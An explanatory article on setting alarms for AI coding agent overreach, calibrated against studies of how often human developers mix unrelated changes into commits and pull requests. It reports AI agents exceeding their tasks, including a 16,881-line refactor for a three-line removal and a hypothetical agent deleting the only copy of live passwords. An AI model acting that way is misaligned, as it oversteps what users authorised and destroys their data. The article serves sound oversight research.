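# Using human developers' rate of unrelated changes to set alarms for AI coding agent overreach

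## What is an overreach alarm, and why compare agents with human developers?

An overreach alarm is an automatic check that warns a person when an AI coding agent seems to have gone well beyond its assigned task. A coding agent is an AI system, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI or OpenHands, that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to complete a task. Qu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) that these products work on developers' own machines, where they can execute commands, change files and use the network, and that users rarely list what is off-limits. The agent has to infer the limits from context, and it sometimes infers them wrongly.

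Human developers sometimes make edits nobody asked for. Someone fixing a bug may also correct a misleading name or tidy a nearby function. An alarm that went off at every unrequested edit would therefore flag good work along with real overreach. Whoever builds the alarm needs to know roughly how much unrequested change is normal, and the natural place to look is the record of what human developers do.

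### The timeout example

Suppose a web shop sends each order to an outside payment service and gives up if no answer arrives within 10 seconds. Customers complain, and somebody opens a ticket (a written request for work, also known as an issue): payments time out too early, please raise the limit to 30 seconds. A developer, human or AI, takes the ticket and edits the code. The core of the result looks like this:

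```diff
 def charge(order):
-    r = post(PAYMENT_URL, order, timeout=10)
-    return r.status
+    response = post(PAYMENT_URL, order, timeout=30)
+    return response.status
```

This display is a *diff*. Lines with a minus sign are the old version, lines with a plus sign are the new one, and the rest is context. The developer saves a set of changes to the project's files as a *commit*, then opens a *pull request*, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a parallel version of the project) into another. During code review, colleagues read the diff, comment on particular lines, and accept the change or send it back. This is a sensible time for an alarm because a person is already about to make a decision.

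The ticket called for one number to change. The whole patch does four more things:

- It renames the variable `r` to `response`, as the diff shows.
- It reformats the rest of the file, which alters the spacing and quotation marks on 140 lines and nothing else.
- It adds a test, a small program that checks that a payment still goes through when the answer takes 20 seconds.
- It raises the default timeout in a settings file that every other service in the company reads. (The payment code ignores that default, since it sets its own limit.)

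By Google's written guidelines, two of the extras are welcome and two should have come separately. *Small CLs*, Google's guide for developers submitting code changes ("CL" is Google's term for a change that goes to review), allows a small clean-up such as a better local variable name in the same change as a bug fix, and expects related tests there too. Larger refactoring, which means restructuring code without meaning to change what it does, should go in a change of its own. The guide also suggests sending configuration separately from the code that uses it, partly because that makes the change easier to undo. Google's guide for reviewers, in the copy that Advinans keeps online, asks developers to submit reformatting alone, because otherwise it is hard to see what else is changing. Of the four extras, only the shared setting could break something for another team.

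### Two real patches

*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of overreach. An issue asked for the removal of three lines of dead code (code with no remaining use), and the agent's pull request made 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files. Developers on the project compared the effect to a buffer overflow, a security flaw in which data spills past the memory reserved for it. Google considers 100 lines a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines usually too large, and it allows reviewers to reject a change for its size alone. An alarm based on almost any line count and threshold would have caught this pull request, and so would anyone who opened it.

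The other case in the same paper is less lopsided, and it happens to resemble the timeout example. The task was to raise a timeout so as to repair a flaky test, one that passes or fails unpredictably. The agent wrapped the new value in a good deal of defensive code, meaning extra guards against things going wrong. A maintainer replied, "Please limit the changes to absolute minimum," and the project wanted the surplus removed before the patch could proceed. Another team might have called the same code careful. An alarm has to earn its keep on patches like this one. (Tian and colleagues picked both cases as illustrations, so neither is evidence of how often such things happen.)

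### Purpose, need, request and authority

People who say agents are "changing too much" often conflate four kinds of edit: those that serve some purpose other than the task, those the tests do not need, those nobody requested, and those nobody authorised. The four are easy to confuse because they overlap a lot, but the timeout patch shows that they differ.

Researchers of software history have studied *purpose* longer than the other three. A *tangled commit* is a commit that serves more than one purpose, such as a bug fix mixed with a clean-up, and *untangling* it means separating its changes into groups that each serve one purpose. An *incidental edit* is a change that a developer makes during a task but for a different purpose, whether or not it does harm. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had four people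 label each changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. The labels separated the fix itself from tests, documentation, whitespace, refactoring and unrelated improvements. They estimated that the fix made up 17% to 32% of the changes, though much of the rest was tests and documentation that belong with a fix.

In the timeout patch, the rename and the reformatting clearly serve a purpose other than the fix. The new test supports the fix. The change to the shared setting is harder to classify, because the ticket was about longer timeouts and a labeller could reasonably label it "fix".

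*Need* has a stricter definition, based on an experiment. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) split a patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, revert one block at a time, and rerun the tests that define success on the task. A block is needed only if the tests fail without it. Their worked example is a date-reading function that crashes on empty text when it should return nothing. An imaginary agent submits four blocks: the fix, a check on the type of the input, a leftover logging line and a renamed variable. The tests fail only when the fix is reverted, so one block in four is needed.

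None of the four extras in the timeout patch is needed to pass a task test that checks for a 30-second limit. But the same procedure would count the rename as necessary, because the rename is on the same line as the new timeout and reverting both at once makes the test fail. Goel and colleagues list such mixed blocks among the limits of their method. They also exclude edits to test files from their main count, since the benchmark's grading overwrites those files and a reviewer may well want the new tests.

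When Goel and colleagues graded human developers' patches in this way, 33% of the code blocks were "unneeded", meaning they were not required to pass the tests. Further checks on nearly all of those blocks found that removing them changed the program's behaviour in 84% of cases, but the tests never exercised that behaviour. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the unneeded share as an upper bound on true excess.

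*Request* is the literal reading of the ticket, and all four extras fail it. But much of what competent developers routinely do fails it too. A patch with no unrequested edits would have no new test, and at Google it would not meet the company's own rules.

An overreach alarm is meant to detect actions that an agent had no authority to take. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if it lies outside what the user's request authorised, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a sensitive location such as a folder of access keys. They separate this from lack of skill, since an agent can finish the task and still do damage along the way. In their leading example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two rubbish files and an old-looking file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. An agent that deletes all three tidies the folder but also destroys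 the passwords.

That definition depends mostly on the word "implicitly", so we need two terms. The *mandate* is what a reasonable requester would understand themselves to have authorised. *Overreach* means edits or actions that go materially beyond the mandate. The person who wrote the timeout ticket would surely accept a test and would hardly notice the rename, but they did not agree to change how long every other team's service waits, and they probably had no right to.

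| Edit in the timeout patch | Does it serve another purpose? | Do the task's tests need it? | Did anyone request it? | Is it within the mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limit from 10 to 30 seconds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renamed variable | Yes | No | No | Yes, in most teams |
| Reformatted file | Yes | No | No | Depends on the team; a nuisance at worst |
| New test | No | No | No | Yes |
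| Higher shared default | Arguable | No | No | No |

The only extra edit that overreaches, the change to the shared setting, is one line long, while the most harmless one, the reformatting, takes up 140 lines. An alarm that counts lines would therefore react to the wrong edit, and an alarm that looks for edits made for a purpose other than the task might miss the shared setting. Some overreach also never appears in the diff. Projects commonly keep password files out of their recorded history, in which case the deletion in the tidy-up example would show up only in a log of the agent's actions, not in a pull request.

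### A score and a threshold

An alarm consists of a score and a threshold. A program computes the score from the patch or from the log of the agent's actions. The score could be the number of lines changed, refactorings, or unneeded blocks, or perhaps a second AI model's estimate of how likely it is that something is wrong. A person gets a warning when the score exceeds the threshold. All of these scores are indirect measures of whether the agent stayed within its authority.

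Three numbers describe how well an alarm works. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pull requests, 20 contain real overreach. The alarm flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 acceptable ones.

- The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of real overreach that the alarm flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable changes that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged changes that are real overreach: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

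The alarm has poor precision. It wrongly flags only one acceptable change in twenty, but acceptable changes are so much more common than unacceptable ones that three out of four warnings are false and waste someone's time.

Methods that catch more are usually less precise. Goel and colleagues found this when they tried to remove unneeded code (not overreach as such) from agents' patches. In one attempt, they asked each model to justify every piece of its final diff and drop what it could not justify. About 66% of the dropped code was truly unneeded, but the models found only 36% of the unneeded code. In another, a program removed every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's tests and the project's existing tests. On the smaller set of patches where this was possible, the program found 67% of the unneeded code, but only 46% of what it removed was truly unneeded.

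If the threshold is zero, a single incidental edit triggers a warning, so the rename alone would set off the alarm for the timeout patch. Tian and colleagues searched for refactorings in 128 human-written patches that a benchmark of real Java issues uses as its correct solutions. None of the issues was primarily a request for refactoring, yet 47 of the patches, or 37%, contained at least one. If those patches count as acceptable work, an alarm with a threshold of zero refactorings has a false alarm rate of 37%.

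The same alarm would have gone off on only 21% of the 3,691 agent patches in the study, a lower rate than for accepted human solutions, so it does not pick out overreach. The agent patches came from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 21% figure is no guide to current agents. A zero threshold also ignores the size of the unrelated changes, treating one renamed variable the same as 16,881 lines of restructuring.

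A zero threshold can still be appropriate for things that acceptable work never contains. But for incidental edits, the threshold has to be above the normal human rate. We therefore need to know how often humans make such edits, and whether agents make them at a different rate when given the same kind of task and measured the same way.

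## How often do human developers mix unrelated changes into a commit?

Published estimates range from about 3% to about 50%, and much of that spread comes from what the researchers chose to count. Herbold and colleagues, whose labelled bug fixes came up in the previous section, got figures from 3% to 47% for the share of bugs affected in the same set of commits, depending on which extra edits they treated as a problem and how they handled doubtful lines.

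Researchers counted unrelated changes to find out how much noise they add to project histories, which many research tools learn from. A defect predictor, for example, learns which files are likely to contain bugs from the files that past bug fixes changed. If a developer fixes a bug and tidies an unrelated file in the same commit, the predictor wrongly treats the second file as buggy too. Researchers mostly counted the kinds of unrelated changes that would cause errors in their own tools. They were not trying to measure how often developers exceed a request, so anyone building an alarm needs to interpret these numbers carefully.

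### Whole commits, and the 15% that became a minimum

Later papers often give the rate of tangled bug fixes as 15%. The figure goes back to Herzig and Zeller's 2013 paper *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, which examined more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects. Each commit message mentioned a resolved issue. Herzig and Zeller classified a commit as tangled if it clearly dealt with more than one issue or contained extra work such as a clean-up, and as atomic if it clearly had a single purpose. They left the rest undecided.

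The abstract of their paper gives the share of tangled bug fixes as "up to 15%", the results section as up to 16%, and the conclusion as up to 20%. The longer journal version, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2015), gives 7% to 20%. Some later citations turn the maximum into a minimum. Herbold and colleagues cite the original as "at least 15%", and *ChangeBeadsThreader* (2020), which describes an untangling tool, gives "more than 15%".

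Herzig and Zeller's own counts for bug fixes show how little the 15% has to stand on:

| Project | Bug fixes | Tangled | Single-purpose | Undecided | Tangled, as a share of all fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgoUML | 343 | 68 | 116 | 159 | 19.8% |
| Google Web Toolkit | 316 | 47 | 27 | 242 | 14.9% |
| Jaxen | 31 | 5 | 26 | 0 | 16.1% |
| JRuby | 2,209 | 156 | 64 | 1,989 | 7.1% |
| XStream | 148 | 22 | 18 | 108 | 14.9% |
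| All five | 3,047 | 298 | 251 | 2,498 | 9.8% |

The true rate is between 9.8% (298 of 3,047 fixes), if every undecided fix was single-purpose, and 91.8% (2,796 of 3,047), if every undecided fix was tangled. Narrowing that range requires further assumptions. The 15% figure may come from the simple average of the five project percentages, which is 14.6%, but that average gives Jaxen's 31 fixes the same weight as JRuby's 2,209.

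Excluding the undecided fixes leaves 549, of which 298 (54%) were tangled. But the decided fixes are probably a skewed sample. A commit message that ends "Also contains some formatting and cleanup" is enough to show that a commit is tangled, whereas to call a commit single-purpose, an outsider has to be sure that no line in it does anything else. JRuby has the lowest tangled rate in the table, 7.1%, because Herzig and Zeller could not decide on nine out of ten of its fixes. Of the JRuby fixes they did decide, 71% were tangled.

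Jaxen is the only project with no undecided fixes, and its rate was 16% (5 out of 31), so 15% might be about right after all. But the sample is tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 7% to 33%.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2013), in *Filtering noise in mixed-purpose fixing commits to improve defect prediction and localization*, found that 11% to 39% of bug-fixing commits in several open-source projects also made other changes. Herbold and colleagues give the totals as 297 of 1,296 commits (23%) from eight projects. Nguyen and colleagues counted even fairly small extras, such as documentation and formatting. *FixMiner* (2018), a paper on automatic program repair, gives an example of an even smaller one, a Google Web Toolkit patch that adds a warning about a certain type of web page and also corrects a typo. The strict definition counts that whole commit as tangled because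 it includes unrelated changes of any size.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that in 3% to 41% of the mixed commits, the developer's message did not mention the other changes. An alarm that compares a patch with its author's description would therefore flag a fair amount of ordinary human work, at least in some projects.

According to Herbold and colleagues' review, Kirinuki, Higo and colleagues (2014), in *Hey! Are You Committing Tangled Changes?*, ran an automatic filter over 2,000 commits and checked the 63 that it picked out. They judged 27 tangled and 23 not tangled, and could not decide on 13. The true rate could be much higher than 27 in 2,000 (1.4%), because nobody checked the other 1,937 commits for tangled ones that the filter missed. The study is more useful for showing what developers mix in, which was mostly logging, extra checks on conditions, and refactoring.

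### Files that had no part in the fix

*Potential Biases in Bug Localization* (Kochhar, Tian and Lo, 2014) counted the unrelated files in bug fixes from three Java projects. According to Herbold and colleagues' summary, 140 of the 498 files changed in the fixes for 100 bugs, or 28%, did not contribute to the correction. This matters for testing tools that read a bug report and guess which source file contains the bug. People usually test such a tool against the list of files that developers changed in the real fix, and that list is wrong if developers changed some of those files for another reason.

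Mills and colleagues (2020) did the same kind of work on a larger scale, with 803 bugs from fifteen Java projects. Of 2,311 file changes, 1,157 (50%) did not count as part of the fix. This is the top of the usual range, and it depends on an odd rule that treats all purely added code as tangled. The rule makes sense for their purpose, since a tool cannot find a bug in a file that did not exist when someone reported the bug. But it means that even a fix consisting of new code counts as an unrelated change. Herbold and colleagues think the real figure lies between 32% and 50%. Tests made up another 31% of what Mills and colleagues called tangled, so the new test in the timeout patch would also have counted as tangled.

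In *On the Influence of Biases in Bug Localization*, Widyasari, Haryono and colleagues repeated Kochhar and colleagues' study on Python projects from a newer collection of bug reports. They found that 30% of the reports they checked for this problem had at least one file on the list that did not contain the bug. This is a share of bug reports, so it can't be compared directly with Kochhar's 28%, which is a share of files.

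### Lines and methods

Counting smaller pieces shows how much of a commit is extra, unlike a yes-or-no label for the whole commit. In *Non-Essential Changes in Version Histories*, Kawrykow and Robillard (2011) wrote a program to find cosmetic, or "non-essential", changes in 24,459 commits from seven Java systems. These include renamed local variables, redundant keywords, and the edits that a rename requires elsewhere in the code. They excluded whitespace and comments. They counted by method, a named block of code that does one job.

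Of 80,378 updates to methods, 7,211 (9.0%) were purely cosmetic. The rate ranged from 2.6% to 15.5% across systems. Herbold and colleagues mistakenly cite this as up to 15.5% of *commits*. Among commits that updated a method, 8.8% had at least one purely cosmetic method update.

Cosmetic changes are not always unrelated, though. In one commit to Azureus, a file-sharing program, a developer renamed a class "to make it easier on my brain". This altered 77 methods and more than 700 lines, nearly all as an automatic consequence of the new name. An alarm based on line count will eventually go off for a commit like this, even though the commit has only one purpose.

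Kawrykow and Robillard found that larger commits had a higher share of purely cosmetic method updates, which may be their most useful result for setting an alarm. The share was 2.6% in commits that touched one to three methods, 7.8% in those that touched four to 19, and 14.2% in those that touched 20 or more. Commits in the largest group were only 2.4% of the total but contained 56% of all the cosmetic updates. An alarm threshold based on a single human rate would therefore be too high for small patches and too low for large ones.

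Herbold and colleagues labelled the individual lines changed in 3,498 commits from projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organisation. The commits fixed 2,328 bugs and changed 289,904 lines. Four people labelled each line, and a label counted only if at least three of them chose it. The table has separate figures for production code, meaning Java files other than tests and examples.

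| Label | Share of all changed lines | Share of changed lines in production code | Commits with at least one such line in production code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% | 95.5% |
| Test | 39.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% | 49.4% |
| Whitespace only | 4.1% | 7.4% | 46.9% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Not the fix, but no agreement on what else | 6.0% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
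| No agreement on whether it was the fix | 8.9% | 14.3% | 29.7% |

Only a quarter of the changed lines fix the bug, and most of the rest are tests and documentation. In production code, about half of the changed lines fix the bug, and just over 4% were labelled as refactoring or unrelated improvement by all labellers or all but one.

A few very large commits pull the production figure down. In the median commit, 75% of the changed production lines belonged to the fix, well above the 49.2% for all production lines pooled together. For changed lines of every kind, the median was 25%. (The 17% to 32% quoted in the previous section comes from the paper's abstract. Its discussion has 22% to 38%.)

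### How far the labellers agreed

Herbold and colleagues recruited 64 people to do the labelling, all with a computing degree or at least a year of Java experience. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the average agreement between labellers on a line, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how common each label is. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The result was 0.67, which is "substantial" on the conventional scale.

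That is respectable, but more than half of the lines were tests or documentation, which are easy to recognise. Production code is harder, and the labellers could not agree on whether 14.3% of its lines belonged to the fix.

Most of the disputed lines reflect real disagreement about what the line was for, rather than carelessness. Herbold and colleagues took the lines on which three people agreed and one did not, treated the odd vote as a slip, and estimated that a labeller slips on about 9% of production lines. If slips are independent and happen with probability p, the chance that exactly two of four labellers slip on the same line is 6p²(1 − p)². With p = 0.09, that is about 4%, less than a third of the observed rate.

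The labellers disagreed mainly over whether a line was a bug fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement. This is a problem because an alarm for incidental edits depends on the same distinction. At least three labellers agreed on "unrelated improvement" for only 824 production lines. On another 8,251 lines, only two of the four chose that label. If all of those lines were unrelated improvements, the share in production code would be 6.3%, ten times the 0.6% in the table. The 2.9% of commits with an unrelated improvement is therefore a minimum, and the true figure may be much higher.

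It is unclear whether the labelling errors overstate or understate tangling overall. Herbold and colleagues note that unsure labellers may have chosen "bug fix" by default, which would hide some tangling, but they have no data on this. The labellers were mostly judging other people's projects, and a project's own developers might have quickly settled many of the disputed lines. People who label commits to calibrate an alarm will often be outsiders too, though.

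### Why the estimates differ so much

The main results from the Herbold data and the earlier studies are below. The counts for Kochhar, Kirinuki and Mills and the sample size for Nguyen come from Herbold and colleagues' review.

| Study | Sample | Unit | Result | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawrykow and Robillard (2011) | 24,459 commits, 7 Java systems | Updated method | 9.0% purely cosmetic (2.6% to 15.5% by system) | Leaves out whitespace and comments; cosmetic edits may be the commit's purpose |
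| Herzig and Zeller (2013) | 3,047 bug fixes, 5 Java projects | Commit | At least 9.8% tangled, at most 91.8% | 82% of fixes undecided |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2013) | 1,296 bug fixes, 8 projects | Commit | 23% tangled (range 11% to 39%) | Counts documentation and formatting |
| Kochhar and colleagues (2014) | 498 file changes for 100 bugs, 3 Java projects | File | 28% not part of the fix | Small sample |
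| Kirinuki and colleagues (2014) | 2,000 commits, 63 checked by hand | Commit | 27 tangled, 23 not, 13 undecided | Gives no overall rate |
| Mills and colleagues (2020) | 2,311 file changes for 803 bugs, 15 Java projects | File | 50% not part of the fix (perhaps 32%) | Counts tests and all purely added code as tangled |
| Herbold and colleagues (2020) | 289,904 lines in 3,498 bug-fixing commits, 28 Java projects | Line | 25.1% of all lines fix the bug; 49.2% in production code | 14.3% of production lines in dispute |

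The rate depends heavily on whether one counts commits or lines. In Herbold's data, whitespace edits make up 7.4% of changed production lines but appear in 46.9% of commits, because developers make them often and keep them small.

*Tests and other supporting files* matter even more. Herbold and colleagues imitated Mills and colleagues' method by measuring the share of changed Java files that contained no part of the fix. They got 39% to 48%, which is in line with Mills and well above Kochhar's 28%. For production files alone, the share in the same commits was 7% to 21%. Most of the apparent tangling was in files that a reviewer might well have wanted in the commit.

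The estimates also depend on how undecided cases are counted. Herbold and colleagues found that the share of bugs whose fix included some refactoring or unrelated improvement in production code was 12% if every disputed line belonged to the fix, and 35% if every disputed line was an unrelated improvement. Herzig and Zeller's interval is even wider for the same reason, at 10% to 92%. Herbold and colleagues consider their result a replication of the "at least 15%" they attribute to Herzig and Zeller. It is compatible with the original counts, but almost any result would be, because the original interval is so wide.

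The 3% and the 47% at the start of this section both concern defect prediction. The 3% covers only the labelling of the fixes, and is based on the assumptions that software can filter out every refactoring and that all disputed lines belong to the fix. The 47% is based on the opposite assumptions. It also includes cases where an extra edit would mislead a search for the earlier commit that introduced the bug. This is a serious problem for researchers but doesn't matter to code reviewers.

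Sampling can bias the measured rate in either direction. Kirinuki and colleagues checked only commits that already looked suspicious, which can push the rate up. Some well-known collections of bugs have the opposite bias. The developers of Defects4J, a standard set of Java bugs, removed unrelated changes from the fixes by hand. BugsJS, a similar set for JavaScript, includes only fixes that touch at most three files and 50 lines and contain no refactoring or unrelated improvements. These choices are sensible for testing repair tools, but anyone who used the "human patches" in these collections as a human baseline would wrongly conclude that developers almost never make incidental edits.

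### Refactoring in passing

Refactoring is the incidental edit that an alarm can most easily search for. Developers often refactor in the middle of other work, a finding Kawrykow and Robillard credit to an earlier study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues. Kawrykow and Robillard's own data support it, since in 79% of cases, purely cosmetic method updates were in the same commit as substantive ones. Also citing Murphy-Hill's work, Herzig and Zeller report that developers frequently don't mention their refactoring, so a search of commit messages will miss a lot of it.

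Estimates differ between studies. Herbold and colleagues found refactoring in the production code of 7.8% of bug-fixing commits, while Tian and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found it in 37% of the human patches from a benchmark. Some of that gap may come from the different projects and tasks, but the definitions differ too. Tian and colleagues counted any patch that contained refactoring. Herbold's labellers had to choose one label per line, so they could label a refactoring that helped to fix the bug as "bug fix".

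Changes that looked like refactoring were quite often part of the bug fix. To save time, Herbold and colleagues ran RefactoringMiner, a program that detects refactorings, and showed its suggestions to the labellers. It marked 23,682 lines. For 21.6% of them, the labellers agreed that the line was part of the bug fix. The study used version 1.0 of the program, and later versions may do better. Herzig and Zeller also think a refactoring can be part of a fix, as when a misleading method name causes a bug and the developer renames the method.

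An alarm therefore has to use the same detector for the human rate and the agent's score. If the baseline were the 7.8% from human labels and an automatic detector scored the agent, the agent would look worse than a human even if it wrote exactly the same patches.

Herzig and colleagues give two reasons why developers mix changes, based on reading commits and talking to engineers. Sometimes the changes cannot be separated, as when a developer fixes a bug by rewriting a whole function and thereby also completes a requested improvement. Sometimes the developer could separate them but has no incentive to, since employers reward people for shipping features and fixing severe bugs. Herzig and Zeller conclude that such tangled changes are natural and that nobody should forbid them. Still, the second reason shows why not everything human developers do should be treated as good practice.

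### How far the human figures carry over

Almost all of this evidence concerns bug fixes in open-source Java projects. Herbold's 28 projects all belong to Apache, which has unusually high standards for tracking issues, and the commits date from 2001 to 2019. Widyasari and colleagues add some Python, but only for bug reports and whole files. Developers at a private company with strict reviewers, or on a weekend project without reviewers, could have quite different habits.

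Studies focus on bug fixes partly for convenience. Herzig and Zeller explain that an outsider can hardly judge whether a commit is tangled without a document describing the intended change. They also looked at commits for every kind of issue, including new features, and found that 564 of 7,202 (7.8%) were tangled. But they could not decide on 86% of the commits, so this does not show that feature work has fewer tangled commits. It could well have more, because bug fixes tend to be smaller than other changes, and Kawrykow and Robillard found more cosmetic edits in larger commits. The rates in this section are therefore a guess at best for an agent that mostly builds features.

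These commits mostly predate AI coding assistants, which makes them useful as a purely human baseline, but they also reflect older tools and habits. A team could sample its own recent commits instead. However, developers may have written some of those with an assistant, in which case the baseline would already include some of the AI overreach the alarm is supposed to measure.

### Which figure fits which alarm

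The right human figure depends on what triggers the alarm. If ordinary human bug fixes count as acceptable work, the figures below are rough false alarm rates for a threshold of zero, except where noted.

- **Any formatting change in production code.** About 47% of human bug-fixing commits contain one. An alarm like this would be useless in most projects, unless an automatic formatter already keeps such edits out.
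- **Any refactoring or unrelated improvement in production code.** The best available range is 12% to 35% of bugs. This is the closest match to what people usually mean by a developer slipping in something extra, and the width of the range comes mainly from lines that the labellers could not agree on.
- **Any unrelated improvement, leaving refactoring aside.** At least 2.9% of commits contain one. Given the 8,251 lines with a split vote, it would be unwise to plan on a rate that low.
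- **Any production file that has no part in the fix.** The range is 7% to 21%, but this is a share of changed files. Most patches with several files get several chances to set off the alarm, so the rate per patch could be higher. Widyasari's 30% of bug reports is a per-bug figure, though for Python and with a different labelling method.
- **A low share of lines devoted to the task.** Here the threshold cannot be zero, and the medians are the place to start. In half of human bug-fixing commits, no more than 25% of all changed lines fix the bug, so an alarm that expects a majority would go off on most of them. In production code the median is 75%, which makes the production share a far better score.

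An alarm based on unneeded edits requires an experiment rather than labels. Herzig and Zeller describe an early experiment in which Dallmeier (2010) reduced bug fixes from two open-source projects to the changes that made the tests pass. On average, only half of the changed statements were necessary. The other half may still have been related to the task, as with Goel and colleagues' unneeded blocks.

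These figures can't be used to set an alarm for overreach itself, because the labellers judged what each line was for, not whether the developer had permission to change it. They could have labelled an edit like the one to the shared setting in the timeout patch as part of the fix.

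## How far do human pull requests stray from their purpose, and what do reviewers accept?

In the two largest counts, between a fifth and two-fifths of the changes developers sent for review contained parts that could have been submitted separately. Nobody has a good figure for how often reviewers accept those parts, because researchers who study reviewers' objections have mostly looked at changes that were not accepted.

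The figures in the previous section are mostly about commits, but a reviewer usually judges a whole pull request, which may contain several. Suppose the developer in the timeout example makes three commits. One raises the payment limit and adds the test, one reformats the file, and one raises the shared default. A study of tangled commits would count none of them, because each has a single purpose, even though the pull request does three things. A developer might also tidy something in one commit and undo it in the next, which leaves a tangled commit inside a pull request with a single purpose. A commit-level rate could therefore be too low or too high for an alarm that runs at review.

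### How many changes could be split

Barnett, Bird and colleagues (2015), in *Helping Developers Help Themselves*, took a random 1,000 of the changesets that Microsoft developers submitted for review while building Office 2013. (A changeset here does the same job as a pull request.) Their program, ClusterChanges, starts with the blocks of changed lines in a diff and links two blocks if any of these is true:

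- Both blocks are in the same method.
- One block changes the definition of something, such as a method or a field, and the other changes code that uses it.
- Both blocks change code that uses the same thing, and its definition is in the changeset but has not itself changed.

If A links to B and B links to C, all three form one group. A group is "trivial" if it is a single block or sits entirely inside one method. Nearly 42% of the changesets had two or more non-trivial groups, and 45% had exactly one.

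This count misses most small extras. In the timeout patch, the renamed variable is in the same method as the new limit, so the two edits would be grouped together. The 42% refers to larger, separate pieces of work combined in one change.

Separate groups also may not serve separate purposes, since one bug may need fixing in two unconnected places. To check, Barnett and colleagues interviewed 20 developers who had just submitted a change with two to five non-trivial groups. Sixteen agreed with the program's grouping. Of the other four, two thought their change was one piece of work, and two accepted the non-trivial groups but wanted some trivial ones combined. So 18 of the 20 accepted that their change had at least two independent parts. This is good support for the method, although an independent part can still be something the ticket called for.

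For *Automatic Decomposition of Code Review Changesets in Open Source Software Projects* (2016), Freire rebuilt the program for Java and ran it on 1,000 pull requests, 100 from each of ten popular GitHub projects. About 22% had more than one non-trivial group, roughly half the Microsoft rate. The pull requests were generally smaller than the Office changesets, which probably explains part of the gap.

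Freire treats the 22% as a maximum because the program never put unrelated blocks in the same group in a hand-checked sample, so if anything it splits too much. But the 22% leaves out trivial groups, and small unrelated edits often fall into those. Among 50 pull requests with at most one non-trivial group, Freire found two that clearly mixed purposes, one of them a bug fix with a refactoring. Barnett and colleagues found six in a similar sample of 50. Scaled up, those cases would add about three percentage points to the GitHub figure and seven to the Microsoft one. The program also separates some related changes, for example when a developer makes the same rename in many methods or when a web framework calls the changed methods indirectly.

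In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, Tao and Kim (2015) read revisions from four open-source Java projects and counted the issues each one dealt with. They included every revision from a set period that changed at least two lines of source code. Of these 453 revisions, 78 (17%) dealt with more than one issue.

| Project | Revisions | With more than one issue | Average lines changed |
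|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 137 | 11 (8%) | 26 |
| Xerces | 116 | 21 (18%) | 64 |
| Commons Math | 107 | 19 (18%) | 85 |
| JFreeChart | 93 | 27 (29%) | 145 |

These revisions are commits, not pull requests, so the 17% belongs with the previous section's figures, though it has the advantage of covering all kinds of work and not just bug fixes. Tao and Kim relied mainly on the developers' messages and checked the code when a message was unclear, so they probably missed some unrelated changes that the messages didn't mention. The rate was lowest in the project with the smallest changes and highest in the one with the largest. Four projects are weak evidence of a pattern, but Kawrykow and Robillard saw the same one for cosmetic edits.

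### What reviewers object to

Reviewers sometimes reject a patch because it includes unrelated changes. Tao and Kim give two examples, from Xerces and Eclipse, in which reviewers rejected a patch and asked for the unrelated changes to be removed as a requirement. They also quote a milder reaction from Gson, a Google library, where a reviewer wrote of an already committed revision, "I would have preferred to have two different commits."

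In *Writing Acceptable Patches*, Tao, Han and Kim (2014) read the review comments on 300 patches that Eclipse and Mozilla reviewers had explicitly rejected. Unnecessary changes made up 11.9% of the reasons for rejection, behind only suboptimal solutions (24.6%) and incomplete fixes (22.3%). Excessive size made up 0.3%.

The 11.9% is a share of the reasons given for rejecting patches, not a share of patches, and a reviewer can give several reasons for one patch (one of Tao and colleagues' examples has six). The "unnecessary" category also covers more than unrelated work. Its sample comment concerns a redundant check in the code, which could easily have been part of an attempt at the fix. Rejection often just meant that the developer had to revise the patch. Tao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that developers resubmitted nearly 40% of Firefox patches at least once.

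They also surveyed 246 Eclipse and Mozilla developers, who rated unnecessary changes as a significantly stronger reason for rejection than size. One wrote, "Why is the patch large? If it's necessary, that's not a problem." Reviewers seem to care about size mainly as a sign of other problems, which is another reason not to rely on line counts alone. When asked for reasons missing from the list, nine developers cited a lack of tests, the most common answer. Reviewers complain when tests like the unrequested one in the timeout patch are missing.

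Reviewers seldom kill a change outright for being mixed. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Why is my code change abandoned?*, classified 1,459 abandoned changes from Eclipse, LibreOffice, OpenStack and Qt. Only 28 (1.9%) ended because they needed splitting, and another 65 (4.5%) because they were not worth making. Even the 28 are not all refusals of the content. One Eclipse developer told Wang and colleagues about splitting a change into three at a reviewer's request, getting all three accepted, and then abandoning the original. (The percentages apply only to changes with a clear reason. Wang and colleagues started with 4,000 and dropped those whose reasons they could not work out.)

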